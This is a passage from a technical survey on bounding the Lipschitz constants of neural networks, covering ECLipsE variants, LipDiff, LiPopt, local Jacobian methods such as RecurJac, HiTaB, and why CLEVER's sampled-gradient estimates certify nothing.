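For classification, ECLipsE-Fast also needs only one pass through the network to cover every pair of classes, because its weights don't depend on the output layer. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the output rows of classes i and j, the constant for their score difference is the square root of (wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀM⁻¹(wᵢ − wⱼ). LipSDP needs a separate semidefinite program for each of the 45 pairs of digits.

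### Better weights without a solver

ECLipsE-Fast's choice of weights is only one of many. Syed and Hu show that the recursion gives a valid bound whenever, at every layer,

Tₖ⁻¹ − ½Γₖ has only positive eigenvalues, where Γₖ = WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ.

Finding weights therefore means finding a diagonal matrix larger than a known matrix. Several formulas from linear algebra give such a matrix, and each contains a number c that the user can tune.

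- ECLipsE-SN gives every neuron the weight c/σ, with c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast is the case c = 1.
- ECLipsE-GC divides c by the sum of the absolute values in the neuron's row of Γₖ. It uses Gershgorin's theorem, which limits eigenvalues by such row sums. ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns first.
- ECLipsE-Shift takes the diagonal of ½Γₖ and adds c times the norm of what is left, with c greater than 1. The weights are the reciprocals of the results.

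For the small network, Γ₁ is [4, 2; 2, 1]. ECLipsE-SN with c = 1.52 lowers the bound from 2.35 to 2.08, which is LipSDP-Layer's optimum. The row sums of Γ₁ are 6 and 3, so ECLipsE-GC with c = 1.5 gives the weights 1/4 and 1/2. These are the optimal LipSDP-Neuron weights, and they give a bound of exactly 2 without optimizing anything except c.

The best formula varies on larger networks. Syed and Hu tested a digit classifier with 100 neurons per layer and a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons.

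| Formula | Digit classifier | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-Fast | 18.79 | 74.57 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 17.40 | 74.57 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 18.23 | 67.64 |
| ECLipsE-GCS | 17.71 | 91.33 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 17.32 | 74.40 |

Setting c to 1.3 improved ECLipsE-SN on the digit classifiers but made it worse on the random networks. Since every formula gives a valid bound for every allowed c, a user can try them all and keep the smallest result. The two formulas based on row sums are faster than ECLipsE-Fast because they don't require computing singular values.

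Errors in σ matter less here than in the product bound. If power iteration underestimates σ in ECLipsE-Fast, the weights are slightly too large, but the condition still holds as long as the estimate exceeds half the true value. The recursion then computes the correct Mₖ for the weights it used. Only the final norm needs a proven upper bound, and for a single score difference this norm reduces to a scalar.

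### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, keep all the layers together but change the kind of solver. Their method, LipDiff, turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the LipSDP matrix. The constraint says that λ is not negative, and we can replace it with a penalty by minimizing

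ρ + C · max(0, −λ)

over ρ and the nonnegative weights. If C is large enough, the minimum is the same as LipSDP's. To compute λ and its gradient, one only has to multiply the matrix by vectors, so standard deep learning software can run the search by gradient descent on a graphics processor.

If C is large enough, every value of this objective is a valid bound on the squared Lipschitz constant, so the search can safely stop early. It is always enough to set C to 1 plus the sum of the squared product bounds for the first hidden layer, the first two hidden layers, and so on up to the last. In a deep network this sum can be so large that even a slightly negative λ makes the bound too loose to be useful.

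That may be why results for LipDiff differ so much. In an example that Wang and colleagues published with their code, LipSDP computed a bound of 4.82 in 47 seconds for a digit classifier with 203,530 parameters, and LipDiff computed 4.98 in 10 seconds. On Xu and Sivaranjani's random networks, LipDiff's bound was 1.7 times the product bound with 20 layers of 80 neurons, and 2.6 million times the product bound with 50 layers of 40.

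The way λ is computed also affects whether the bound is valid. For large matrices, LipDiff uses the Lanczos method, which approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so the penalty and the resulting bound can be too small. A certificate requires a proven lower limit on λ at the end of the search.

Wang et al. report bounds for large ImageNet networks. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ran LipDiff on a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, which took 8.2 hours and 117 gigabytes. The result was 52,546. With a constant of that size, a margin of 10 certifies a Euclidean radius of only about 0.0001. The version with exact eigenvalues could not run at this scale. (The comparison also lists a product bound of 195,633, but for a network with much lower accuracy, so the ratio of the two numbers doesn't measure LipDiff's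 improvement.)

Ul Abdeen and colleagues propose a training method that needs much less time and memory, taking 26 minutes and 5.4 gigabytes on the same architecture. It tests each layer's norm only in a small random subspace of its inputs, and they claim the resulting bound holds "with high probability". A probabilistic bound isn't enough for a certificate, and the probability may not be high. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. In a random subspace of 10 dimensions, the largest stretch is typically about 3.3, so the test would accept a limit three times too low.

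### Convolutions as dynamical systems

LipSDP and ECLipsE both work with full weight matrices, so a convolutional layer must first be written out as a very large matrix. In *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, Sulehman and Mu (2024) note that splitting a network into groups of layers, as Fazlyab and colleagues did, makes deep networks manageable but doesn't help with wide layers. Their method partitions the convolutional layers into smaller pieces.

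*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) avoids the large matrix by treating a convolution as a dynamical system that moves across the image and stores the few earlier pixels required for later outputs. For the kernel (1, 2, 1) on a row of pixels, let u be the current pixel, a the previous one and b the one before that. The system stores the pair (a, b), outputs u + 2a + b, and then updates the stored pair to (u, a) for the next step.

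To bound such a system, control theorists look for a storage function, a quantity that depends on the memory and is never negative. Here S(a, b) = 10a² + 4ab + 2b² works, because for all values of u, a and b,

16u² − (u + 2a + b)² = S(u, a) − S(a, b) + 4(u − a)² + (u − b)².

The last two terms are never negative. Summing the equation over all positions cancels every storage term except the first, which is zero because the memory starts empty, and the last, which is not negative. The sum of the squared outputs is therefore at most 16 times the sum of the squared inputs, so the layer's norm is at most 4 for a zero-padded row of any length. The proof involves only three numbers at a time.

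In general, the storage function is an unknown matrix that must satisfy a semidefinite constraint whose size depends on the kernel and the number of channels but not on the image size. An image needs two memories, one for each direction of movement. The activations contribute the usual slope constraints, with one weight per channel because the same condition repeats at every pixel. Pauli and colleagues link the layers with a recursion similar to ECLipsE's, with one matrix constraint per layer, and also cover residual layers.

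Pooling layers can also be included. Average pooling is a convolution with a fixed kernel and a stride. Max pooling is nonlinear, but the change in a window's maximum never exceeds the largest change inside the window. The squared change in the maximum is therefore at most the sum of the squared changes in the window, which is again a quadratic constraint.

The smaller problem can give a looser bound than LipSDP on the full matrices. LipSDP can weight each pixel of a channel separately, which helps near the edges, and it chooses the weights of all layers together. With two directions of movement, the storage condition is also sufficient but no longer necessary, so even a single convolution's norm may be overestimated.

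### The gradient norm as a polynomial

All of these methods measure changes in the Euclidean norm, and converting their bounds to the maximum norm can make them much looser. LiPopt, which Latorre and colleagues introduced in 2020, can work directly with the maximum norm. It treats finding the largest gradient norm as a polynomial optimization problem.

For a single score or score difference f, we maximize t · ∇f over all input directions t of length at most 1. If we treat the activation slopes as free variables s, the chain rule makes this a polynomial in t and s whose degree is the number of hidden layers plus one. For g, the polynomial is t(2s₁ − s₂), with t between −1 and 1 and both slopes between 0 and 1.

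We can prove an upper bound on a polynomial by writing the bound minus the polynomial as a sum of terms that are clearly nonnegative. For g,

2 − t(2s₁ − s₂) = (1 + t)(1 − s₁) + (1 − t)s₁ + (1 − t)(1 − s₂) + s₂.

Every factor on the right is nonnegative within the allowed ranges, so the constant is at most 2. To find such a proof automatically, LiPopt lists all products of the factors up to some degree and gives each an unknown nonnegative coefficient. Matching the coefficients of the two sides gives linear equations, so a linear program finds the smallest bound that has a proof of this form. Raising the degree gives bounds that approach the polynomial's maximum.

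This is the free-slope maximum, so it can still exceed the true constant. Narrowing each slope's range to the values it takes in a region gives a local bound. Latorre and colleagues assume differentiable activations, but the bound also holds for ReLU.

The linear programs suit the maximum norm because its unit ball is a box. For the Euclidean norm, LiPopt can use semidefinite programs. Kuang and colleagues describe only this semidefinite version, while Sulehman and Mu describe LiPopt as a linear-programming method. Xue and colleagues report that LipSDP gives tighter bounds than LiPopt in Euclidean-norm experiments, so LiPopt's advantage is in the maximum norm.

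LiPopt depends on sparsity because the number of products grows quickly. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 984 variables and a polynomial of degree 3, so it needs about 1.3 billion products. If each neuron connects to only a few others, no term of the polynomial combines distant variables, and LiPopt needs only the products within small, overlapping groups of variables. A group of 20 variables has 12,341 products, so a thousand groups have about 12 million. Convolutional and pruned networks have this structure, but fully connected ones mostly don't. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) reports that, among methods that bound a network's outputs, semidefinite relaxations are tighter than linear ones but scale worse, and that using sparsity that follows the network's layers recovers part of the speed.

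Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, tie the slopes to the inputs. If z is a ReLU's input and s its slope, two polynomial conditions describe the kink:

s(s − 1) = 0 and (2s − 1)z ≥ 0.

The first makes s either 0 or 1, and the second gives it the right value on each side of zero. The biases enter through z, so this approach can exclude activation patterns that LipSDP and LiPopt allow. For example, the true constant of ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 1) is 1, but LipSDP can't return less than 2 because free slopes allow the first neuron to be active while the second is inactive. The new conditions exclude that pattern because it would require x to be both at least 0 and at most −1.

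To find a proof, Chen's group multiplies the conditions by sums of squares instead of nonnegative numbers, which leads to a hierarchy of semidefinite programs. The hierarchy gives global and local bounds for both the Euclidean and the maximum norm, since polynomial inequalities describe both unit balls. For the same digit classifier, however, the variables now include the input, and the matrix at the second level has about 1.6 million rows. The matrix at the first level has only 1,769 rows, but that level can't represent a polynomial of degree 3. Chen's group therefore uses the first level for all the variables together and adds higher-degree terms only for small groups of variables.

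### The largest networks so far

Xu and Sivaranjani's tests are the clearest evidence of how large a fully connected network each method can handle. The table lists the largest networks each method could process within its time limit, which was 15 minutes for LipSDP and 30 minutes for the other two.

| Method | Network | Time | Share of product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 20 layers of 100 | 13 minutes | 80% |
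| LipSDP-Layer | 50 layers of 60 | 12 minutes | 81% |
| ECLipsE | 50 layers of 200 | 23 minutes | 77% |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50 layers of 1,000 | 16 seconds | 91% |

The fastest method improved the product bound by only 9 percent on the largest network, and its advantage shrank steadily as the layers widened. Its successor, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, includes a variant whose running time also grows linearly with depth and whose bounds are about as tight as LipSDP-Neuron's or tighter.

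The ResNet-18 for ImageNet is the largest network described here, but its bound relied on approximate eigenvalues. In September 2026, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* still presented ECLipsE, its variants and the first-order methods as the scalable alternatives to LipSDP. None of these methods yet combines LipSDP's accuracy with a proven bound for a network as large as that ResNet-18.

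## Local constants from bounds on the Jacobian

LipSDP and most of its faster successors bound the global constant, so they have to allow every ReLU to be on or off. Inside a small ball around one input, many ReLUs can't switch. Local methods use this to bound the Jacobian over the ball, and the largest norm the Jacobian can have there bounds the local constant.

### Which neurons can switch

A ReLU network's Jacobian is a product of fixed weight matrices and diagonal matrices of slopes, so only the slopes depend on the input. Every local method therefore starts, like LipMIP, by bounding each neuron's input over the region. Interval arithmetic is enough for this, though linear bound propagation gives tighter ranges. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the ranges to sort the neurons into always on, always off and undecided.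 Only the undecided neurons, whose slopes can be anything from 0 to 1, make the Jacobian uncertain. The biases, which LipSDP ignores, matter here because they shift the ranges.

For any x in the ball of radius r around 3, the small network's two ReLU inputs, 2x and x − 1, lie within 2r of 6 and within r of 2, respectively.

| Radius r | First neuron | Second neuron | Possible slopes of g | Bound K(r) | Certified radius |
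|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | on | on | 1 | 1 | r |
| 2 to 3 | on | undecided | 1 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| above 3 | undecided | undecided | −1 to 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column, the smaller of r and 4/K(r), never exceeds the 2 that the global constant certifies.

Combining the constants of several balls gives a better result. As the input moves away from 3, g falls at a rate of at most 1 for the first two units of distance and at most 2 after that. By distance 3 it has lost at most 2 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 4, so class A stays ahead at every smaller distance, and 3 is the true robust radius. In general, the gradient at distance s from the input has norm at most K(s), so at distance r the gap is still at least

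gap − ∫₀ʳ K(s) ds.

The price is a separate bound for each ball.

### Interval bounds and RecurJac

Fast-Lip, one of the two algorithms that Weng and colleagues introduced, applies interval arithmetic to the chain rule to find an interval for each entry of the Jacobian, then uses these intervals to bound the local constant. LipBaB similarly applies interval arithmetic to the chain rule at every step of its exact search.

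The intervals become loose when the same uncertain slope affects several entries. For example, let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1), with x between −1 and 2, so each neuron can be active or inactive. A second layer computes ReLU(p + q), ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p), and the output is half their sum, which equals the larger of p and q. Since p is never less than q, the output is p, and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

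Interval arithmetic can't tell that p is never less than q. It finds that ReLU(p + q) is always on and leaves the other two second-layer neurons undecided, with slopes s and t. The derivatives of the output with respect to p and q are

J_p = (1 + s − t)/2 and J_q = (1 − s + t)/2,

and each lies between 0 and 1. If a and b are the slopes of the first two neurons, the slope of the whole network is aJ_p + bJ_q. Interval arithmetic bounds this by 2, twice the true constant, because it lets J_p and J_q reach 1 together.

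*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) removes part of this error. Neither J_p nor J_q can be negative, so the slope is largest when a = b = 1. With these values fixed, the weight matrices on either side of the first hidden layer multiply into a single matrix, which leaves a network with one layer fewer. Here J_p + J_q is 1 whatever s and t are, so the bound is exact. RecurJac repeats this step through the layers, which takes at most H times as much computation as Fast-Lip for a network with H layers. A version that works forward from the input usually gives slightly tighter bounds but is much slower.

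RecurJac also covers smooth activations whose slopes are bounded and never negative. For example, if the input of a sigmoid neuron lies between 1 and 3, its slope lies between 0.045 and 0.197, while the maximum over all inputs is 0.25. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fast-Lip gives useful certificates only for networks with fewer than four layers, and RecurJac's constants can be up to two orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's.

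The refinement requires the sign of each derivative. Suppose the output of the example is ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p), which equals |p − q|. The derivative with respect to p is then J = s − t, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and the derivative with respect to q is −J. Neither sign is known, so RecurJac can't fix a or b and falls back on intervals. It bounds aJ and −bJ by 1 each and returns 2, but the true constant is again 1.

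### The Jacobian as a second network

Shi and colleagues treat the chain rule as a second network, whose input is the last weight matrix and whose output is the norm of the Jacobian. Each layer multiplies by a diagonal matrix of slopes and then by a weight matrix. They apply linear bound propagation to this network, which requires linear bounds for its two nonlinear operations, multiplying a derivative by an uncertain slope and taking the norm.

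Take one undecided neuron with slope s between 0 and 1, and let J be the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron's output. Suppose J lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. The product sJ can then take any value between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). A line that stays above all these values must be at least 0 at J = L, where s may be 0, and at least U at J = U, where s may be 1. The lowest such line passes through both points. The same reasoning from below gives the other line, so

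L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ sJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of bounding lines is tighter than the sloped pair at any point between L and U. RecurJac's interval is equivalent to two horizontal lines, at L and U. If L = −1.5 and U = 1.5, the sloped lines bound sJ between −0.75 and 0.75 at J = 0, while the horizontal lines bound it between −1.5 and 1.5. From L to U, the sloped lines enclose half as much area as the horizontal ones.

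The larger advantage is that the bounds still contain J, so terms from different neurons can cancel. For |p − q|, where L = −1 and U = 1, the upper lines give

aJ ≤ (J + 1)/2 and −bJ ≤ (1 − J)/2.

Their sum is exactly 1. The lower lines give −1 in the same way, so the bound is the true constant.

Their work uses the maximum norm for both inputs and outputs, so the corresponding norm of each score's gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If an entry v lies between L and U, then |v| lies on or below the straight line from |L| at v = L to |U| at v = U. For an entry between −1 and 3, this line gives a bound of 1.5 at v = 0, while RecurJac uses 3 for every v.

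To bound the local constant, the algorithm replaces the norm with its linear bound, then substitutes the bounds layer by layer until it reaches the last weight matrix. That matrix is known, so the result is a number. The algorithm finds the limits L and U for each layer by starting the same procedure at that layer. Because the method works on a computation graph, it handles convolutions without writing them out as large matrices.

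If both methods use the same ranges for the neuron inputs, the sloped linear bounds give a constant at least as tight as RecurJac's. In practice the ranges may differ, which is probably why RecurJac did better on one small two-layer network. Its bound was 15.45, compared with 16.00 from the linear bounds and an exact constant of 15.42.

### Splitting undecided neurons

Branch and bound tightens the result if time allows. As in LipBaB, the algorithm repeatedly splits the cases with the loosest bounds on an undecided neuron, and the bound is valid even if the algorithm stops early. Once a neuron's slope is known, the product of that slope with J needs no relaxation. To choose which neuron to split, the algorithm multiplies the area between the two sloped lines, (U − L)²/2, by the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound.

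Splitting on one neuron doesn't update the input ranges of the others, so the search can keep combinations of neuron states that no input produces and finish with a bound above the exact constant. On a network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, it finished in 14 seconds, well within its 60-second limit, with a bound of 15.82. LipMIP took 404 seconds to compute the exact constant, 15.71.

In 2022, Shi and colleagues reported the following average bounds for the first 100 test images of handwritten digits.

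| Method | 3-layer network | Time | Convolutional network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 3,257 | under 0.01 seconds | 80,240 | under 0.01 seconds |
| RecurJac | 1,091 | 0.2 seconds | 12,515 | 115 seconds |
| Linear bounds | 688 | 5 seconds | 5,473 | 8 seconds |
| Linear bounds with branching | 397 | 52 seconds | 5,459 | 60 seconds |

LipBaB reached 948 on the 3-layer network in about a minute. LipMIP's upper bound after two minutes was still 14,219, more than four times the product bound. Branching lowered the linear bound by 42 percent on the 3-layer network, which has 40 hidden neurons, but by only 0.3 percent on the convolutional network, which has about 9,000. Each split fixes the state of only one neuron, so a minute of splitting barely changes the bound for a network that large.

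These constants apply to the whole score vector, so by the radius theorem for the maximum norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by twice the constant. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a margin of 10 and a constant of 397 certify a radius of about 0.013, or about three steps on the scale from 0 to 255, provided the constant holds on a ball at least that large. The product bound certifies less than half a step. For the convolutional network, even the best constant certifies about a quarter of a step.

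For a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, linear bounds reduced the constant from 365 million to 1.05 million, which is still far too large for a useful certificate. Shi and colleagues say the method is hard to extend to networks with tens of convolutional layers. They also expect it to be looser in the Euclidean norm because it bounds each entry of the Jacobian separately.

The separate bounds on the Jacobian's entries can also show the sign of each derivative. On census data, Shi and colleagues proved that a network's score for high income rises with weekly working hours, over the feature's whole range, for 98 percent of the people tested. RecurJac proved this for 95 percent.

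### Local slopes in the semidefinite bound

For the Euclidean norm, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses the same local information in the layer-by-layer semidefinite method. After each layer, ECLipsE has a matrix M that defines an ellipsoid containing the possible changes in the layer's output. The local version uses this matrix to determine which neurons in the next layer can switch.

1. For a neuron with incoming weights w, compute √(wM⁻¹wᵀ). This bounds how fast the neuron's input can change when the network's input changes.
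2. Multiply by the radius of the ball. The neuron's input stays within this distance of its value at the centre.
3. Convert the range into limits on the neuron's slope.
4. Use these limits in the semidefinite program for the layer, which gives the next M.

For the small network with x = 3 and a radius of 2, the first hidden neuron's input is 6 at the centre and changes at a rate of at most 2, so it lies between 2 and 10. The second neuron's input lies between 0 and 4. Both neurons are always on within this radius, so the bound on the local Lipschitz constant is 1.

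If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the algorithm multiplies the weights on either side into one matrix. For the earlier pair of inverse matrices, the bound is 1 wherever both neurons are on, compared with 5.05 over all inputs. When only some of the slopes are known, the paper proves that narrower limits on the slopes never raise the optimum of the full semidefinite program.

A closed-form variant avoids semidefinite programs but uses less of this information. It sets every positive lower slope limit to 0, so it treats an always-on neuron as undecided unless the whole layer is decided. At x = 3 with a radius of 2.5, the first neuron of the small network is always on and the second is undecided. The most accurate variant returns the exact constant, 2, while the closed-form variant returns 2.35, the same as the global method ECLipsE-Fast.

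The paper measured how the bounds tighten as the ball's radius shrinks from 5 to 1/3125, using random networks with 128 neurons per layer. Their activation was leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 below zero instead of 0. For the network with 30 layers, the product bound was 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. The bound from the most accurate variant dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and the bound from a faster variant dropped at 1/125. At the smallest radii, both were close to 0.0015. The gradient norm at the centre can't exceed the local constant, so these bounds are nearly exact. The size of the improvement is weaker evidence about trained networks, because this random network was extremely flat around the chosen point.

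On a digit classifier trained to have small derivatives, the average certified radius was 6.14 times the radius from the product bound. That factor includes the gains from both the semidefinite method and the use of a small region.

Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, get a local Euclidean bound from matrix norms alone. They split each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For slopes between 0 and 1, the linear part can have slope ½, which leaves a remainder with slopes between −½ and ½. With one hidden layer, the bound is

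½ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ + ½ · ‖W₂W₁‖.

For g, this is ½ · √10 + ½ · 1 ≈ 2.08, the same as LipSDP-Layer's optimum. If the region is small enough that both neurons are always on, the linear part has slope 1, the remainder vanishes, and the bound is 1.

### How fast the gradient can change

With smooth activations such as tanh, the gradient at the input itself also limits the gradients nearby. Suppose the gradient of a score difference g changes by at most M times the distance between two inputs, in the Euclidean norm. At distance s from x, its norm is then at most ‖∇g(x)‖ + Ms. Using this as K(s) in the integral for nested balls shows that the gap at distance r is at least

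gap − ‖∇g(x)‖ · r − ½Mr².

For example, let the gap be 4, the gradient norm at x be 1, the global Lipschitz constant L be 2 and M be 0.5. The Lipschitz constant alone certifies a radius of 2, while the new formula certifies 2.47. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives 2(L − ‖∇g(x)‖)/M as the distance up to which such a bound is at least as tight as the one from L. This distance is 4 in the example. Both bounds are valid, so a certificate can use whichever gives the larger radius.

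Their method, HiTaB, adds one more order. It also uses the Hessian at x, the matrix of second derivatives, together with a bound N on how fast the Hessian changes. The gap at distance r is then at least

gap − ‖∇g(x)‖ · r − ½λr² − ⅙Nr³,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of −g at x, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. This improves on the previous formula for r up to 3(M − λ)/N. The new part of the work is an algorithm that computes N layer by layer. It combines Lipschitz bounds on each layer's output and derivatives with bounds on the derivatives of the activation function.

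Entesari and Fazlyab tested it on a simulated quadrotor controlled by a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. To enclose all the states the quadrotor could reach over ten time steps, they split the set of inputs until the bounds were accurate enough. They compared it with Sharifi and Fazlyab's method, which uses the gradient and a bound on its rate of change.

| Tolerance | Method | Pieces | Time |
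|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient only | 908,000 | 320 seconds |
| 0.01 | HiTaB | 120,000 | 109 seconds |
| 0.001 | Gradient only | 1,613,000 | 555 seconds |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 435,000 | 531 seconds |

At the finer tolerance, HiTaB needed about a quarter as many pieces but saved almost no time, because each piece also requires a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue. The experiments compute the eigenvalue directly, but for larger networks the paper suggests power iteration. Power iteration approaches the eigenvalue from below, so a certificate would need to correct for the underestimate.

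None of these formulas works for ReLU networks. The slope of g in the small network jumps from 2 to 1 at x = 1, so no finite M bounds how fast the slope changes.

### Why the advantage fades in larger regions

Bounds on the local constant usually rise faster than the constant itself as the region grows. Shi and colleagues measured this on the network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, for balls in the maximum norm.

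| Method | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search (LipMIP) | 15.49 | 15.71 | unfinished | unfinished |
| Linear bounds with branching | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |
| Linear bounds | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| LipSDP (global) | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| Product bound (global) | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

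At a radius of 0.01, all the local methods give the exact constant. At 0.2, RecurJac's bound is almost twice the product bound, and the linear bound doesn't fall below LipSDP's global bound even after a minute of branching. The global bounds also hold inside the ball, so the true local constant at this radius is at most 27.27.

The local bounds get worse because an undecided neuron prevents the weights on either side of it from cancelling. With intervals, the algorithm has to add absolute values instead. A 64 × 64 matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1 has a spectral norm of about 16, but taking the absolute value of every entry raises the norm to 64. A layer full of undecided neurons can loosen the bound by a similar factor of about four, and these factors multiply with depth. The sloped lines recover only part of the loss.

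This also suggests that the table's product bound, 33.02, is the product of the layers' Euclidean norms converted to the maximum norm, as LipSDP's value is. Interval bounds can never exceed the product of the layers' maximum norms, because that product already adds up absolute values.

Depth has a similar effect at a fixed radius. For an eight-layer network with 32 neurons per layer and a radius of 0.1, RecurJac's bound was 195, slightly above the product bound of 181. Linear bounds gave 36, or 30 after branching, and LipSDP's global bound was 49.

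For large regions, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* recommends global methods such as ECLipsE, because the local constant is then close to the global one and takes more work to bound. A user who has both bounds can certify with the smaller one.

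## Estimates from sampled gradients, and why they certify nothing

Bounds on the Jacobian become loose or slow to compute on large image classifiers, but a single backward pass computes the gradient at one input, even for a very large network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which estimates the local Lipschitz constant from many such gradients.

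### How CLEVER computes a score

Let g be the score difference between the predicted class and one rival.

1. Draw a batch of points uniformly at random from a ball of radius R around the input.
2. Compute the gradient of g at each point, take its dual norm, and keep the largest value in the batch.
3. Repeat this for many batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. Its distribution function is exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards, so a is the largest value it allows.
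5. Use the fitted end point a as the local constant. The score is min(g(x)/a, R).

If an attacker may aim for any class, the score is the smallest of the scores for each rival class. By default, CLEVER uses R = 5 and 500 batches of 1,024 points, or 512,000 gradients per image and rival. On one graphics processor, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, both ImageNet classifiers. A full run therefore takes between 24 and 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually give a similar score.

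CLEVER fits a distribution to extrapolate beyond the largest sampled gradient, which is usually smaller than the true maximum. By extreme value theory, if the maximum of n independent samples, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution with some spread as n grows, that distribution must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family. CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family because the gradients of a Lipschitz function are bounded, and only that family has a largest possible value.

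In 1996, Wood and Zhang fitted the same distribution to slopes between pairs of sampled points. This works badly when the function has many inputs, because a random pair measures the slope in a random direction. For a linear function of 784 pixels, that slope is typically about 1/28 of the gradient's length. On one digit classifier, the method gave an average radius of 9.6, but an attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 2.0.

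For the small network at x = 3 with R = 4, the slope is 2 on an eighth of the interval. A batch of 1,024 points is practically certain to include that stretch, so every batch maximum is 2 and there is no spread to fit a distribution to. Taking 2 as the constant gives a score of min(4/2, 4) = 2, the same radius the exact constant certifies. The score is correct, but the samples don't prove that the slope never exceeds 2.

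### Comparison with attacks

Weng and colleagues computed scores for 11 networks and compared them with the distances to adversarial examples that two attacks found on the same images. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest successful change, while the other attack repeatedly steps in the direction of the gradient's signs. If a score is a valid radius, no adversarial example can lie closer to the image than that score. The table gives Euclidean results for the ImageNet networks, using Carlini and Wagner's attack with a randomly chosen target class.

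| Network | Average score | Average attack distance | Images with a score above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |

Weng and colleagues describe the score as accurate for most images and the excess on Inception-v3 as fairly small. But for every image in the last column, the attack found an adversarial example inside the supposedly safe ball. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score against the second-ranked class was 0.599, more than twice the average attack distance of 0.262.

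For the other images, the comparison doesn't confirm the score either. The attack distance is only an upper limit on the true radius, so a score below it can still be too high.

### What the samples can miss

Even the largest sampled gradient is only a lower bound on the local constant. Consider the score difference

g(x) = 1 − 1000 · ReLU(x − 0.5) + 1000 · ReLU(x − 0.502).

The function g equals 1 up to x = 0.5, falls to −1 at x = 0.502 and stays there. At x = 0 the true robust radius is 0.501, where g reaches zero. The drop occupies a thousandth of the interval from −1 to 1, so 500 uniform samples all miss it with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. When they all miss, every sampled gradient is 0, so the estimated constant is 0 and the claimed radius extends to the end of the interval, at 1.

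CLEVER's default 512,000 samples would almost certainly hit this drop. If we narrow it to two millionths, though, they miss it with a probability of about 60 percent. For any fixed number of samples, there is a ReLU network that defeats them. (Checking the scores as well would expose the error here, because about a quarter of the samples land where g is −1. A narrow dip that returned to 1 would escape both checks.)

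The valid methods certify small but correct radii for this function. The product bound is 2,000, which certifies a radius of 0.0005. A local method can prove that both ReLUs are off throughout the ball of radius 0.5, so g is constant there and the certified radius is 0.5.

Sampling is also less informative in high dimensions, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so only about 4 in 10¹⁴ uniform samples from a Euclidean ball of radius 5 around it fall within 4.95 of the centre. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, Carlini and Wagner's attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.195. Samples almost never land that close to the image, so a steep region there would not affect the score.

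*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that sampled slopes fail to estimate the Lipschitz constant to accuracy δ. With n samples and d inputs, this probability is at most 3 · exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)). For δ = 0.1, the factor δ^(2d−1) is 0.1 with one input and 10⁻¹⁹ with ten. Computing the bound also requires knowing the constant κ.

### Whether the distribution fits

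Extrapolation could make up for missed gradients only if the maxima follow the assumed reverse Weibull distribution. Boundedness alone doesn't ensure this, because the maxima of some bounded quantities approach the Gumbel family instead. *SCORE* (2026) applies extreme value theory to the stability of control systems. It adds a condition on how the sampled quantity behaves near its maximum, and derives the reverse Weibull family from that.

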